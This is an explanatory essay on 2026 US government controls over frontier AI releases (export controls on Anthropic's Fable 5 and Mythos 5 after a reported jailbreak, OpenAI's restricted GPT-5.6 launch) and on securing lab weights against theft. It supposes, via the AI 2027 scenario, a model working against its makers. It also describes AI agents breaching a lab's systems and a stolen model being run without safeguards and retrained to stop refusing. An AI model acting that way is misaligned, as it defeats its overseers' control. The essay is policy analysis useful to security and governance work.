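The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

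The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Business customers made this harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a company might build Fable into a tool that its foreign employees use, or into software that sends requests automatically. Anthropic would see a request from an American company without knowing who was behind it. It therefore shut off both models for everyone that night, though customers could still use its older models.

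### How the models came back

Officials and Anthropic then negotiated daily for two weeks. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The letter also let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again but kept the export controls on Fable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government released the model with fewer safeguards first, which makes sense if its main concern was who could use the models.

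Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The commerce secretary had found the old safeguards inadequate, but Anthropic reported that testers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, considered both the old and the new ones extraordinarily strong. CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of what the testers thought.

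In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Reuters, which saw Lutnick's letter of June 30, reported that he reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic made its own promises that day. It would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and have its staff work alongside government testers. It would also report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Trump's June order had presented early access as voluntary, but Anthropic could now lose the right to sell a model abroad if it refused.

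After the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give other partners access to Mythos 5, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on which ones could have it.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, the kind of private notice it had earlier used to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in a fixed group of countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd, because the order applied to foreigners from every country and did not explain what military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. Lutnick also cited a part of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision fits a new AI model better, but it still applies only if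 there is an export.

Fable's users send prompts over the internet and get answers, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein thinks the weights would be the easiest thing to control, since they are the technology itself. But a control covering only the weights would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, through the deemed-export rule, and might keep some of the researchers best able to fix a jailbreak away from the model. If the control lasted, it would also make hiring foreign talent very hard for American labs.

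Commerce could also argue that some of the models' answers are controlled technology. The export regulations cover information necessary to develop or use items on the control list, which includes some hacking tools. That argument might justify a ban on certain answers, but Lutnick's letter named the models, not specific answers.

To ban all foreign use, Commerce would probably have to show that letting someone use a model "releases" its technology. Harvard Law Review calls that argument "a considerable stretch". Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It also excludes machine-readable object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

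The department's best argument concerns distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of copying its models' abilities this way. A competitor might therefore gain much of what export controls are meant to protect without seeing the weights. But this is a better reason to stop mass querying than to cut off foreigners who use the models for everyday work.

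In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. This suggests that lawmakers thought existing law did not already cover such use. The Treasury has stretched its sanctions powers to cover some cloud services, but those powers come from a different statute, which protects "informational materials" from control.

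The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, arguing among other things that Fable and its answers are informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were legal. The department can still threaten to use this untested power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns of uncertainty across the cloud-computing industry, since many companies offer other firms' models to customers around the world.

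### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI released its next model family, GPT-5.6, on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. It had been showing the models to the government for about a month and had planned to make them generally available. The White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked it to start with a smaller group, according to Quartz (2026).

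About 20 companies got access at first. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to release the models in stages, but had not expected officials to approve each partner.

OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the fastest way to a general release, but it objected publicly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. OpenAI also judged that Sol, the most powerful of the three models, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, 12 days after the preview began.

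| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| What it used | A licence requirement, with a threat of criminal charges | A request |
| Who had access | No customers for two weeks, then more than 100 organisations for Mythos 5 only | About 20 companies at first |
| Time until the government allowed a general release | 18 days for Fable 5 | 12 days |

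OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune (2026)). Nobody had ordered OpenAI to act, but it made its choice while its main competitor's best public model was still offline.

### Is this licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company needs official permission to offer its product. The June 12 letter required only one company to get a licence, and only for foreign users. GPT-5.6 needed no licence, but its general release still didn't happen until officials agreed.

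In August, Adam Conner argued in the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amounted to licensing. He wrote that the government now decided what standards a model must meet, who got it early and when the public could have it, although no single measure had created this system. A writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's release, calling Trump's order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

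The White House denies this. An official told CNBC in July that testing was voluntary and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported. Sacks had presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety. By these accounts, the government leaves releases to the labs except in an emergency.

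That is a fair account of what the June order requires, but it doesn't fit Altman's description of officials approving individual customers. It also leaves out the threat behind the request. In August, industry executives said skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone raised safety concerns afterwards (Ramkumar 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The critics are right about the pressure, though "system" may be too generous a word, because a normal licensing system has published standards, deadlines and a way to appeal, and the labs had none of these when the government stepped in.

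Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, written before the June 12 order, explains why big labs might accept such an arrangement. It argues that the administration governs by controlling access to things others need, so that it can reward allies and punish opponents. A large lab that helps choose the "trusted partners" can protect its position against smaller competitors. This fits the labs' involvement in drafting the review framework, but OpenAI's complaint about GPT-5.6 suggests they like the arrangement less when it delays their own products.

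Conner worried mainly about favouritism. A president could secretly give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but secret rules would make both hard to detect.

Conner accepted that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wanted Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

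Such a law would also need milder remedies. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials now rely on emergency export controls and private pressure. They could instead give a lab a deadline to fix a particular weakness, and by Sacks's account they first asked Anthropic for a fix. But the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious the weakness was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on added ability.

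### Did politics drive the order?

Many critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again, three months after the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to blacklist the company. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and thought they were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, including GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws.

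But the report that led to the order came from Amazon, which would lose money if Anthropic did badly. The White House also restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later, although OpenAI had much better relations with it. And the government lifted the controls after a technical fix, without making Anthropic give up its lawsuits or its limits on military use.

Political hostility therefore seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it may have made officials less patient with Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable and more willing to choose the harshest remedy. Anthropic had its own strong reasons to settle. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be harder if the government might switch off its best product again.

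### Later releases

The administration kept its influence over releases after July. People familiar with its plans told CNBC labs would need explicit approval for the partners given early access to future models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen most of these partners themselves. OpenAI also delayed its next group of products while officials finished the review framework, Ramkumar reported. People familiar with the framework told him it would probably apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make some of the most powerful models, but Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part.

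In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The institute has a record of finding vulnerabilities, so delaying its work could have made the testing worse. The White House had reversed the decision by October 11, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

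Two days later, Conner published a second article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), in Lawfare. The British reversal had settled one dispute, but the article still listed sharing models with foreign governments among the matters that the unpublished framework left unclear, along with which models the framework covers and who is allowed to read it.

Competition from China added pressure against restricting American models. On July 17 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as Fable and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one independent test. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic a month earlier, now warned that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". If a foreign model with similar abilities is only weeks away, holding back an American one gives defenders a little time to fix their software but cannot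 keep those abilities from attackers for long.

### Control from the outside

In *AI 2027*, the government gains a say over OpenBrain's internal work but lets it release Agent-3-mini to the public despite the danger. In June 2026, by contrast, the real government stopped a public product but took no part in managing Anthropic. It also did not forbid the company's American researchers from using the models to develop better ones.

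The order affected Anthropic's internal work by barring its foreign employees, much as OpenBrain's contract leads it to sideline some of its own. But the restriction on Anthropic was part of a general rule about foreigners, and officials lifted it for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

Unlike the contract in *AI 2027*, export law works on a lab that has no government contract to amend. The Pentagon gave up most of its leverage over Anthropic when it dropped the company as a supplier, and within months the Commerce Department found another source of leverage in export law. But export law applies only when technology reaches a foreigner. If OpenBrain let only American staff inside the United States use Agent-4, the Commerce Department would have no export to stop.

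## Who secures the labs against theft

Export controls can stop a lab from selling a model abroad, but they don't prevent theft. In the AGI scenarios, the government takes over much of the job of preventing it, whereas in 2025 and 2026 the government mostly gave the labs advice.

### What a thief would gain

A frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to run. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Anyone who steals the weights gets the trained model without paying to train it, and needs only enough chips to run it.

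The thief also escapes the lab's safeguards. The classifiers that block dangerous requests to Claude Fable 5 run alongside the model on Anthropic's servers, so a stolen copy could run without them, and the thief could retrain it to stop refusing requests. The lab could not see what the copy was doing or switch it off.

A theft could wipe out the American lead over China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks US labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But the thief would still lack the lab's chips. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent uses the stolen Agent-2 and still advances at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power.

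### The five security levels

In the same report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand one class of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough size of the attack |
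|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A major criminal group, or an insider such as a disgruntled employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading intelligence agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
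| SL5 | One of the most capable agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The experts mostly agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed about what states could. Many of those who worked in national security said the biggest state operations they knew of had never become public. So a lab that has never detected a theft can't assume that none has happened.

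Weights are easier to protect than know-how because they fill a very large file that few people need to read in full. A lab's training methods are spread across its code, its documents and its researchers' heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposed five separate levels for protecting this knowledge, parts of which could leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, had already made a similar distinction by rating the protection of weights and of secrets separately.

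### Security in AI 2027

At the start of 2026, OpenBrain is at SL2, which the AI Futures Project considers typical of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 employees. It reaches SL3 by the middle of the year. That is still a level below what it would need to stop a foreign intelligence agency, so it is no surprise when China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. The government's measures mostly come afterwards:

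| Date in the story | Measure | Cost or result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027, before the theft | The Defense Department adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract | They come too late |
| February 2027, after the theft | Military and intelligence staff join the company's security team | The White House gains a presence inside the lab |
| By May | OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fastest internet connections | A small loss of research speed; another theft would take months |
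| May | Everyone working on the models must have a security clearance within two months | The company sidelines or fires some staff; one spy remains |
| August | The White House orders further cuts to internet connections and wiretaps employees | The wiretaps catch the last Chinese spy |

By May, officials think the weights are safe enough and worry more about secrets. OpenBrain's employees work in an ordinary San Francisco office, and they go to parties and share homes with people from rival labs. The clearance rule removes some foreigners, safety sympathisers and people with suspect political views. But the remaining spy isn't a Chinese national, so screening by nationality alone would have missed him.

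These measures hinder OpenBrain surprisingly little, because AI already does most of its work. The same rules would hinder a real lab more if it still depended on its human researchers. The secrecy also has a diplomatic downside. OpenBrain had promised Britain's AI Security Institute access to models before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so the British learn nothing about its internal models. America's closest intelligence allies get useful information only in August.

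### What the national-project plans demanded

Aschenbrenner wanted most of this much earlier. In *Situational Awareness* he described the labs' security as little better than an ordinary startup's, and he thought stolen training methods could be worth more to China than a far larger computing cluster. To resist a state, he proposed measures including data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified information, pass intensive vetting, accept constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave. Running code would require sign-off from several people, and the NSA would regularly test the defences by trying to break in.

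In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris were more concerned with buildings and supply chains. They doubted that anyone could properly secure existing data centres after construction, and they worried about components made in China. They wanted the government to help design new sites with defences against state attackers built in from the start. That would be expensive, but waiting could cost more because companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres that might need replacing.

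Neither plan would be easy to impose on a company that sells its models. RAND notes that commercial models have to be available online at all times, which limits how far anyone can isolate them. A lab could train a model in a sealed facility, but it would still have to protect every copy it used to serve customers. A national project that never sold its best models would avoid this problem but lose the revenue.

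### What the government did

The AI Action Plan told agencies to help labs protect themselves against hackers and disloyal insiders. It also called for technical standards for high-security data centres, but these were meant for military and intelligence work. A lab that trained its models in other data centres would not have to meet them.

Other federal guidance is also voluntary, and nobody checks whether labs follow it. In April 2024 the NSA and several allied agencies advised organisations that run AI models to keep the weights in a tightly isolated part of their systems and, where feasible, to protect them with special hardware. In draft guidance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, advises developers to consider the risk of theft before training a dangerous model, and to delay the work if they can't protect the model.

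The government and the labs have cooperated more on stopping distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later began sharing information about such attempts, and in April the White House promised to tell American labs what it knew about the attempts. This helps a lab spot suspicious customers, but not an attacker who has stolen the weights and can run the model without an account.

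Labs have a few legal duties to protect their work. A company with a facility clearance must protect classified information under federal rules, but the weights of a commercial model aren't normally classified. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. The law requires them to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. If a Chinese agency stole a model and used it quietly for research, SB 53 would not require the lab to tell the state.

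The White House's September accord with six AI companies is also voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering giving it legal force. An auditor hired under the accord might examine security, but no federal rule specifies which attackers a frontier lab should be able to withstand.

### What level the labs have reached

Since the law sets no level, each lab has written its own.

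| Lab | Security policy | Relation to RAND's levels |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its "ASL-3" safeguards, in use since May 2025, should stop most attackers, but not states that specifically target the company or the most sophisticated insiders | Close to SL3, with gaps for some insiders |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends stronger security as a model gains dangerous abilities | SL2 for some of these abilities, rising to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research |
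| OpenAI | Requires stronger controls once a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field | No level named |

Anthropic introduced ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4. It included more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. In February 2026 the company rewrote its policy, turning some of the most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that one lab could not reach SL5 alone and cited RAND's view that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

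None of the three has publicly claimed to be at SL5. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that probably dates from 2024, most labs were at SL2 or SL3, and SL5 might take five years of research. In *Security*, a talk for the safety organisation FAR.AI, a speaker said that developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Labs have surely improved since then, but outsiders have no independent audit showing by how much.

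Others are trying to make SL5 practical. The first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in May 2026, with requirements meant to let researchers keep working productively. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes and that another group is developing highly secure computing clusters. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing model weights, calls for a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo also thinks AI models will give less wealthy attackers more dangerous hacking abilities. If so, attackers with the budgets in RAND's table will be able to do more each year, and a lab that doesn't improve its defenses will become less secure.

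### Two incidents in autumn 2026

On September 30, OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), the device's contents were encrypted, and OpenAI thought it had been there for about two days.

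After a listening device was found in an OpenAI conference room that had no camera, the company installed one. The FBI says the camera recorded an OpenAI engineer entering and checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Agents arrested the engineer, a Saudi national, on October 9, and OpenAI fired him. His defence has asked the public to withhold judgment. The complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with a recording, and OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

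If the charge is true, this was an attempt to capture conversations, and protecting the weights would not have prevented it. A clearance rule like the one in *AI 2027* might have kept the engineer out, because foreign citizens generally can't get an American clearance, but it would also have kept out innocent foreign colleagues. OpenAI, which had no government staff on its security team, found the device and identified a suspect itself, then called the FBI.

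The other incident involved Anthropic's business systems, which researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered through another company's software in under 12 hours, reaching salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

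The intruders didn't reach the weights, which is reassuring, since a lab should keep them separate from its payroll. A breach of internal messages is more worrying because researchers may discuss training methods in them. Neither incident is evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model, though both happened at companies with strong reasons to prevent intrusions.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was mainly meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, or how well its goals and behaviour match what people want. He said no incident had caused it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical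 employees off work on more capable models, and some of them to alignment.

Anthropic announced the training delay 11 days after its stock market debut, which followed an $81 billion share sale, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). New shareholders would probably prefer a faster release, so the company had a reason not to delay. By delaying, it also in effect admitted that its security in November wasn't good enough for the next generation of models.

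Outsiders can't easily tell how much research Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had finished pretraining some models and would use the time to refine them, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee might expose it. Moving 100 people is better evidence of a real change than the new date alone.

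Six weeks is enough to fix known weaknesses and restrict access to the weights, but not to build a new kind of data centre. If SL5 needs years of research, Anthropic will start training in January without it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought the essay went in the right direction but not far enough, because making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown. The United States doesn't have a lead that long, so he wanted an agreement with China. Theft strengthens his argument, since a stolen model would shorten the lead further.

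### Should the government require more?

The main argument for a binding standard is that a lab pays for its own security, while much of the harm from a theft falls on other people. A lab that slows its research to protect its weights may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Google DeepMind's framework acknowledges that one company's precautions do much less good if others don't take them. China needs to steal only one of several similar models, so it can target the lab with the weakest defences.

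In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a law to govern how fast frontier AI advances, under which the government could block the training or release of models above a certain level of ability unless safety and security had improved to match. This would make every American competitor accept the kind of delay Anthropic chose. The rule would also benefit Anthropic, which has already begun the work, but that doesn't make it a bad rule.

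A good security rule would start near SL3, require SL4 by a set date for the most dangerous models, and have skilled testers try to break in. Requiring SL5 today would be a mistake, because labs could comply only by stopping work. A fixed checklist would be inadequate, because a company can follow every rule on it and still leave an opening that nobody thought to list. The government would have to help, though it has reason to be modest, since RAND counts several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches.

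How much a security rule hurts hiring depends on whether it protects weights or ideas. A lab can do much to protect weights by controlling machines, such as by limiting connections and requiring two people to approve access. RAND's first suggestions also included giving fewer people access and testing for insider threats, according to its newsletter. Many researchers could still work much as before. Protecting ideas means controlling the people who know them, which is why *AI 2027* moves from closing internet connections to clearances and wiretaps. Foreign citizens make up a large part of the labs' research staff, and some of those forced out by a clearance rule might take their knowledge to a competitor abroad.

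Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to examine a model. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* cites a 2023 Stanford brief that praised Meta's Llama 2 because anyone could download, modify and study it. The brief found little evidence at the time that open models added much risk. That argument was fair for Llama 2, but it is much weaker for a model with the hacking abilities of Mythos. Labs could keep such weights closed and still publish their safety methods, or let outside researchers study the model on the lab's machines. Amodei says evaluators with nearly the same access as employees have already started working at Anthropic.

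Security measures that prevent leaks also hinder whistleblowing, and this drawback is the hardest to avoid. In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo about Agent-4 leads to the creation of the Oversight Committee, even though OpenBrain had removed safety sympathisers to prevent leaks. If the security measures had worked perfectly, neither the public nor most of Congress would have learned that the model might be working against its makers.

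SB 53 protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but a state can't protect someone who reveals federally classified information. A federal security law should therefore give employees a safe way to take such concerns to Congress and to an inspector outside the lab's chain of command. It should also require a court order before anyone wiretaps them. Otherwise, officials could use a system built to catch spies against an employee who noticed that a model was dangerous.
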